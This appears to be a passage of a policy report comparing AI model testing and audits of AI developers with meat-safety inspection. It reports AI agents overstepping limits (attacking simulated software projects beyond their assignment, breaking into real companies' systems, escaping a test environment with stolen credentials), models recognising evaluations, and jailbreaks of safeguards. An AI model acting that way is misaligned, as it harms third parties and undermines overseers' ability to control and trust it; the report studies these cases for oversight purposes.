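Evaluators next try to draw out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation, by giving it suitable tools, instructions and computing time. In cyber tests they usually switch off the safeguards too, since a refusal would hide the ability. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, performance was still rising at that limit, so more tokens would probably have produced a higher score. One success proves that a model can do a task,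 but a failure may only mean that it had too little time or the wrong tools.

Scoring a range is fairly simple, because the model either completes the attack or doesn't. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and an earlier version in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent for the newer version and 7 to 65 per cent for the earlier one, so the difference between them could be luck.

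Finally, the developer compares the results with a threshold. An FSIS official can count the positive chicken samples and look up the limit, but AI thresholds are usually descriptions in words, so someone has to judge whether success in a simulation amounts to ability against "many" real systems. After preliminary tests of its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) places Claude Mythos 5.1 above one threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which is giving someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon. "With some uncertainty", it places the model below the next threshold, which is replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

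### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do. A propensity test measures what it tends to do when it has some freedom to choose. A safeguard test measures whether a developer's protections stop people from misusing the model. A good result on one type of test is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

In December 2026 AISI published a capability test on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models' cyber safeguards were off, so the result shows what the models could do for someone who got past those safeguards, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

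An outside evaluator tested two of the same models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so either the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for a model or the samples are small. The improvement between models is much larger than this gap.

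AISI also ran a propensity test on GPT-6 Astra, described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The researchers recorded how often the model attacked simulated open-source software projects outside its assignment. When they did not say whether it could use the internet, it attacked them in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When they prohibited internet access, it attacked them in 2 of 500, or 0.4 per cent. In a subset of runs chosen because the model was more likely to overstep, it tried to ask permission 81 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

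OpenAI tested its models' safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky, so the true figure could be quite different.

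### What tests offer that records cannot

William Tudor, the butcher behind the 2005 outbreak in Wales, deceived inspectors with false records. A developer would find it harder to mislead an outside evaluator about whether a model can break into a network, because the evaluator can watch the model try.

Other people can also repeat tests of a model's outputs. AISI and Irregular used different tasks, and both found a large jump in ability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The British and American governments jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3's score with other models' scores and gives 95 per cent confidence intervals. Anthropic also reports ExploitBench results for its own models.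 In June 2026 AISI said it was releasing parts of its evaluation software for anyone to use.

A concrete test result can also prompt action outside the AI industry. After the Zero Energy test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Hospitals and banks could not have learned how good attackers' tools might become from a document showing that OpenAI had followed its testing procedure.

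Outsiders can't repeat a test without access to the model, and before release they depend on the developer for that access. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 over a remote connection, with some additional information from Anthropic. The arrangement was unpaid, which avoids one of the conflicts of interest in private food audits. But Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

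### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with seeing no failures, at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
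|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1 in 34 | About 29,500 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 10 |
| 3 million | About 1 in a million | About 1 |

Pillsbury faced the same calculation when it made food for astronauts. Testing a model does not use it up, as testing a meal does, so evaluators can run more tests than a food laboratory can. But for harms such as a serious cyberattack, even 10 failures a day would be far too many.

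Some serious failures have been rarer than 1 in 1,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. At that rate, 3,000 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including one. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

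All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. The failures were clustered, as Salmonella is in particular flocks, so the calculation that assumes independent runs is too optimistic. Ten thousand repeats of one task may reveal less than a hundred runs of each of a hundred different tasks.

FSIS samples the chickens a plant is actually producing, whereas AI evaluators have to imagine how people will use a model. In AISI's propensity test, a single instruction about the internet changed the rate of misbehaviour thirtyfold. If half of real assignments left the question open, those figures would imply misbehaviour in about 6 per cent of assignments, and if one in 20 did, about 1 per cent. Nobody can work out the real rate from the test results without knowing how people write their instructions. Evaluators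 can find rare problems sooner by looking for the situations where failure is most likely, but the results don't show how often those problems occur.

### Tests that become too easy

A capability test can show that a model is not dangerous only if the model fails some of it. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the results did not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR said it would need more hard tasks to find that limit by testing alone. Relying partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, it still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

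Benchmarks also go out of date. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the company blog noze, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, or the old ones may have been in the model's training data. The Zero Energy range is also out of date for the Astra models, because they solve it every time and it therefore cannot show how much further their abilities extend.

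### Internal use and later changes

METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published its observations on 9 November. The test did not cover any changes made to the model between those dates. After release, a developer may also retrain a model, alter its safeguards or connect it to new tools. FSIS, by contrast, judges a chicken plant on samples from a rolling 52 weeks.

Testing shortly before release can also come too late, because staff may already be using the model to write code or run experiments. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, before staff use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers internal use and some unreleased models. The developers carry out these checks themselves. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before release as one of three parts of oversight,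 alongside monitoring during use and investigation after incidents.

### Tests that cause harm

Meat inspectors risked spreading bacteria with their hands and knives, and testing an AI model can create risks more directly. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

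AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered their design before resuming most of them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Realistic tests are more informative, but they need strong containment when the ability being tested is dangerous.

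### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from and calculated the share of answers that pointed to a test.

They then measured how well these scores separated the two groups, using the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the result shows that the models can recognise tests, but not that they usually think about whether they are being tested.

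Even when nobody asks them to, some models consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This does not mean that the model was sure it was being evaluated, and even if it was, that would not prove that it behaved differently as a result.

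Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model scored how far this awareness influenced what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached the level at which awareness shaped a substantive choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

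Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it thinks that actions in a simulation have no consequences. The second possibility is more than theoretical, because in the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of its tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tests it mistakes for real use. It would misbehave in 0.1 per cent of all tests, a tenth of the rate to expect when it believes the situation is real. Running more tests would make the 0.1 per cent figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 1 per cent.

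Researchers disagree about how much it matters in practice when models recognise that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed on whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test.

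### Carcass inspection or bacterial sampling?

Capability tests are closer to bacterial sampling. A cyber range measures something very close to the hazard, which carcass inspectors could not do for Salmonella. Evaluators can also improve their estimate by running more attempts, as FSIS could by testing more birds.

Propensity tests are more like carcass inspection when the model recognises that it is being tested. The evaluator sees good behaviour and has to infer that the model will behave well elsewhere, but a model with bad tendencies might behave the same way during the test. More tests of this kind would add little, just as poultry inspectors would gain little from having four seconds per bird instead of two. Tools that read a model's internal activity might eventually reveal what these tests miss, as laboratory testing did for meat inspection, but outsiders can use such tools only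 if the developer gives them deeper access than a remote connection.

Unlike the Salmonella programme, even the best capability tests have no random sample of the real product and no published numerical limit that applies to every producer. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a measure that could provide such a limit.

### Could perplexity serve as a performance standard?

The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. They show the model *N* tokens of text it has not seen and record the probability *p*ᵢ it gave to each token that actually came next. Then

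loss = −(1 ÷ *N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), where the last term is for token *N*

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain value.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's perplexity results and argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also hopes for common limits, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

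Perplexity has advantages as a basis for limits. It is a single number, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase considered it much better than computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power.

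Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve and agreed that the measure is useful for research, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes them.

Perplexity does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score (137 against 149), so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

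Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. A company could stay within the limit by changing its training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Chicken plants also adjusted their efforts to FSIS's thresholds, but they had to produce cleaner chicken to get a better rating.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic may have commercial reasons to prefer other limits, but OpenAI's data support the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that pretraining hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the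 models improved greatly.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of the size of the problem, based on reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capability score still rose 52 per cent as fast as the best such models improved overall (95 per cent range, 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly, and companies under a limit would probably put more effort into the other ways of improving their models.

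FSIS can test every plant's chicken in the same way, but losses are hard to compare across AI developers, who split text into tokens differently and use different test data. Measuring the loss per character instead of per token would remove much of the difference caused by tokenization. Removing the difference in test data would require a shared set of texts that no developer had used in training.

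Perplexity only half meets Coglianese and Lazer's condition for a performance standard, because it is easy to measure but only partly tracks dangerous ability. It would therefore work better as a warning than as a pass mark, much like the generic E. coli tests in the 1996 meat rule. Kaplan wants companies to track three other things: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators can test a finished model for the first two, but to measure the third they need to know how work gets done inside the company.

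## What do audits of AI developers' safety processes examine, and what have they found?

Auditors of a frontier AI developer read the company's risk assessments, question its staff and check that its safeguards run where the company says they do. METR has published several such reviews of Anthropic since October 2025. In the three most recent, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low but disputed part of Anthropic's argument.

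Some faults do not show up in tests of a model. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, which left about 400,000 chats a day unfiltered for eleven months. An evaluator trying to jailbreak the public product could have found the classifiers working well, because the fault was that they did not cover contractors' chats. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August 2026 Risk Report.

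### What an auditor looks at

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's internals, the training process, company staff, governance records and records of how the company uses its computing power. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* adds incident records, monitoring logs and the company's own test results. The table gives examples of the faults an auditor might find in each area.

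| Subject | What the auditor examines | A fault the auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The unredacted report and the test results behind it | The evidence does not support the stated level of risk |
| Training and release | Training records and minutes of safety committees | Managers released a model before meeting their own conditions |
| Security | Access controls and protection of model weights | Too many employees can copy the weights |
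| Internal use | Logs of what AI agents do and of the alerts they trigger | Some agents run without monitoring, or nobody reads the alerts |
| Incidents | Transcripts and incident records | The company missed some cases |
| Everyday practice | Interviews with staff | Employees do not follow the written procedure |

At least two of these faults have occurred at Anthropic. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report describes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The company also missed one of the four incidents in which Claude broke into real companies' systems. It found the overlooked transcripts while collecting material to share with METR, so preparing for an outside review was enough to expose the gap.

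An auditor who reviews the whole company can also consider models that are never released to the public. The August report covers an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. A test that begins when a company offers a model for outside evaluation would miss it.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can report that a company's safeguards work even if one read a slide presentation and the other went through the logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing of AI companies, and several co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models. The proposal would bring more business to organisations like theirs.

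| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, mainly about one system | That system has certain properties, provided the company's information is right | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company | How well the company manages its risks, with fewer assumptions | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
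| AAL-3 | Covers the full range of systems, processes and risks, and takes still less on trust | The same with more confidence, though some deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Also has ways to detect deception by the company | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer says that its bioweapon classifiers screen every conversation. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the classifiers and accept the company's description of where they run. William Tudor, the Welsh butcher who falsified his safety records, could easily have passed an audit like that. At AAL-2, the auditor could ask for logs from each group of users and would probably find unscreened conversations in the contractors' logs. But the company also produces the logs, so to reach AAL-4, the auditor would need a way to know that they were complete and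 genuine.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI. They want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. The auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The comparison with best practice matters because a company could follow its own safety framework perfectly even if the framework demanded little.

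An audit can also go out of date within days. Under the proposal, each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them fails. For example, a finding that depends on a model being unable to evade monitoring would lapse when the company starts using a model that can. Auditors would thoroughly review slow-changing matters such as governance from time to time, with an extra review after a new model or a serious incident.

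### Auditing from inside the company

A developer can also audit itself through an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's controls and reports to the board. Reporting to the board makes it harder for managers to suppress findings that criticise them. Listed companies and banks normally have such a team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes the choices an AI developer would face when setting one up.

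Besides testing models, the audit team could check how systems such as access controls, logging and incident response work in normal use. IT and security auditors already have many of the skills for this. The team could also review governance, including who can stop a release and how employees raise concerns. Governance reviews cost the least and stay valid longest, because committees and reporting lines change slowly. But they are the least direct check on whether a model is dangerous, since a company with well-run committees can still have a dangerous model.

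Timing the audits is harder. By one 2024 estimate, major AI models came out about every 110 days. At that rate, a company that audited its release decisions once a year would make about three release decisions between audits. Quarterly or continuous audits would keep up better but take more of the safety teams' time.

An AI developer can employ its own auditors, pay an outside firm, or combine the two by employing a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Employees pose less risk to company secrets but may be less independent. For the most sensitive material, the company could have auditors examine documents in a clean room, under tight restrictions, or limit how long they have access.

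An internal audit team can examine a developer more often and more deeply than most outsiders can, but it reports to the board, which doesn't have to tell anyone else. Maple Leaf Foods frequently ran its own Listeria tests, and government inspectors never saw the warning signs in the results. In December 2025 the internal audit paper found little evidence that anyone, inside or outside AI developers, was providing assurance about company-wide governance or about whether developers followed their safety frameworks.

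Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it instead lets outside evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. It wants these evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and own no equity in the company they evaluate. Besides METR, it works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

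### METR's first reviews

METR began with a 2025 pilot, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that October.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) used non-public evidence from Anthropic, the model's published system card, outside research and its own tests of the model. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how likely the company's alignment tests were to detect a misaligned model.

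METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had not made it leave out anything important to its conclusions.

The three latest reviews of Anthropic concern two dangers. One is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The other is AI automating research and development (R&D), which could make progress too fast for anyone to manage.

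| Published | Subject | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR's main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated R&D, Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Very low | Agreed | The evidence in the report was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, models as of July 2026 | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | The report came nowhere near ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated R&D, models as of July 2026 | Low | Agreed | The models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

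The May review contains the most specific criticisms. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Even if 15 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not do their job, up to 18 per cent of all staff might disagree, at 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which METR caught because it could compare the summary with non-public information.

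The argument itself had a bigger gap. Anthropic had considered whether the model could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research before reaching that point. METR said that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

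METR published an updated review alongside the original because Anthropic planned to revise its report. METR advised people to read the original, which assessed the version Anthropic first submitted. Even the updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### The October review of misalignment

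Anthropic's August 2026 report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could check Anthropic's reasoning and read passages the public could not see, but they did not examine the company's logs.

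In the argument they examined, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious damage without anyone noticing. It also considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about, citing its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic also relies on safeguards such as monitoring, but rates them as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have hidden, pervasive misalignment.

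In much simplified form, the risk from hidden misalignment is

risk = P(the model is misaligned) × P(it can do serious harm covertly) × P(the safeguards fail)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it are met. A small value for any one of the three keeps the total small, so a reviewer can accept the conclusion while doubting most of the argument. Jurkovic and colleagues did roughly that. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

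The reason matters for later models. If, to use invented figures, the chance of misalignment is 5 per cent, of covert ability 1 per cent and of the safeguards failing 40 per cent, the risk is 1 in 5,000. If the chance of covert ability rises to 50 per cent in a later model and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1 in 100. METR's tests of Mythos 5, one of the models in the report, had already not established an upper limit on its capabilities, so the judgement that they were limited depended partly on other evidence.

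Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Alignment tests are one of Anthropic's main reasons for thinking that hidden misalignment is very unlikely, but Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR was also not confident that the assessment's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one, and an assessment that would probably have had the same result in a more dangerous situation is weak evidence of safety.

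The internal version also led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. METR could report this conclusion but could not show the examples.

In both the May and October reviews, METR found the company's case for its own safety inadequate and accepted the rating largely because the models did not seem capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The process audit was useful for finding weak arguments, but much of the evidence for METR's conclusion came from output inspection, in the form of tests of the models.

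### Who controls access, publication and pay?

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR said it changed none of its own conclusions during Anthropic's review. Anthropic's restraint counts in its favour, but a company with a veto could behave differently if the auditor's findings were worse.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members, that Anthropic provides their computers and workspace, and that they can use nearly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

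*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on much deeper access than the October review. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, since details of how AI speeds up research at one company could help another do the same. METR could disclose that there were redactions and publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

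The redactions matter because the evidence was ambiguous. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that models from July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Other experts might read the same evidence differently, but they cannot see most of it, so the public is not much better able to check METR's work even though greater access made METR better informed.

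Anthropic did not pay METR for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, and METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. However, the Gujarat experiment changed both who paid the auditor and who chose it, and Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Staff also move between the two organisations. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he would soon join METR. Someone who has worked on safety at Anthropic knows where to look for weaknesses, but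 may also be assessing the work of former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move in either direction, public disclosure of financial ties and standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

Gyges's strongest objection is that METR lacks a regulator's power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, and a bank cannot send its supervisors away. FSIS can stop a meat plant's production, while METR can only publish a critical report and rely on the company, its customers or a government to act. Publishing still gives METR some influence. Chicken plants cleaned up when FSIS began to publish their names, although those plants could not refuse to be tested.

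### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

Just over a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety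 concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave a different account in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told he was fired for how he had done it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how employees may work with outside evaluators.

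The two accounts are at least partly compatible. Talking to METR could have been part of Korbak's job, and Korbak could still have broken a rule about what to share or how to share it. OpenAI has not said what information was involved, so outsiders cannot judge whether there was a serious breach or whether the rule was reasonable.

The uncertainty is a problem for auditors who rely on interviews. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Even an employee who believes OpenAI's account does not know exactly what the three did wrong, so the safest response is to tell an evaluator less. An audit agreement could reduce this risk by stating in advance what employees may discuss, with whom and through which channel, and by protecting those who follow these terms. Brundage and colleagues want legal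 protection for good-faith safety research and auditing. Lawmakers could extend that protection to employees who answer an auditor's questions.

### Secrets, scarce auditors and false assurance

Developers have good reason to worry about confidentiality, because an auditor who can see model weights, security flaws or training methods is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. One was the theft of a key that gave access to public AI models, and the other was systematic probing of METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and people they hire to test their security. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or using AI to summarise information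 that the auditor must not see directly. Summaries would protect the secrets, but the AI might omit something important.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. Gyges considers METR too thinly staffed to check Anthropic, and METR has begun to assess other companies too. FSIS had a similar shortage of officers who could judge the science in HACCP plans. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme and an independent body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Accreditation can identify competent auditors, but it doesn't quickly produce more of them. Some of the work doesn't require rare expertise, though, and an experienced IT auditor could check whether a filter runs on contractors' chats without knowing how to train a model.

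Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks auditing is a valuable role for outside groups but worries that talk of it is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. They report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor who declares a company safe on this evidence may give the public too much confidence.

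Her objection applies much more to findings that depend on expert judgement, such as whether the total risk of catastrophe is "low", than to findings of fact. Two competent auditors should agree on whether a company monitors a group of agents, counted its survey answers correctly or included every relevant transcript. METR partly guards against false assurance by explaining why it agrees with a company's rating and what it could not establish. But the company's customers may hear only that an independent evaluator agreed, and when most of the evidence is redacted, even careful readers must rely mostly on that agreement.

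## Could an AI developer run a hazard control plan like a meat plant's?

An AI developer could write a safety plan in the HACCP format, and parts of it would resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI already do. The harder task would be validation, which means showing that the plan would control the hazard if everyone followed it.

The plan below is for an imaginary company. Most of its steps resemble measures that real developers have described, but the numerical limits are hypothetical.

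### A plan for one hazard

In a hazard analysis, a company has to name a specific hazard, as a meat plant names Salmonella. An AI developer could name the hazard that an AI agent it is training, testing or using for its own work enters a system, uses an account or takes data without permission.

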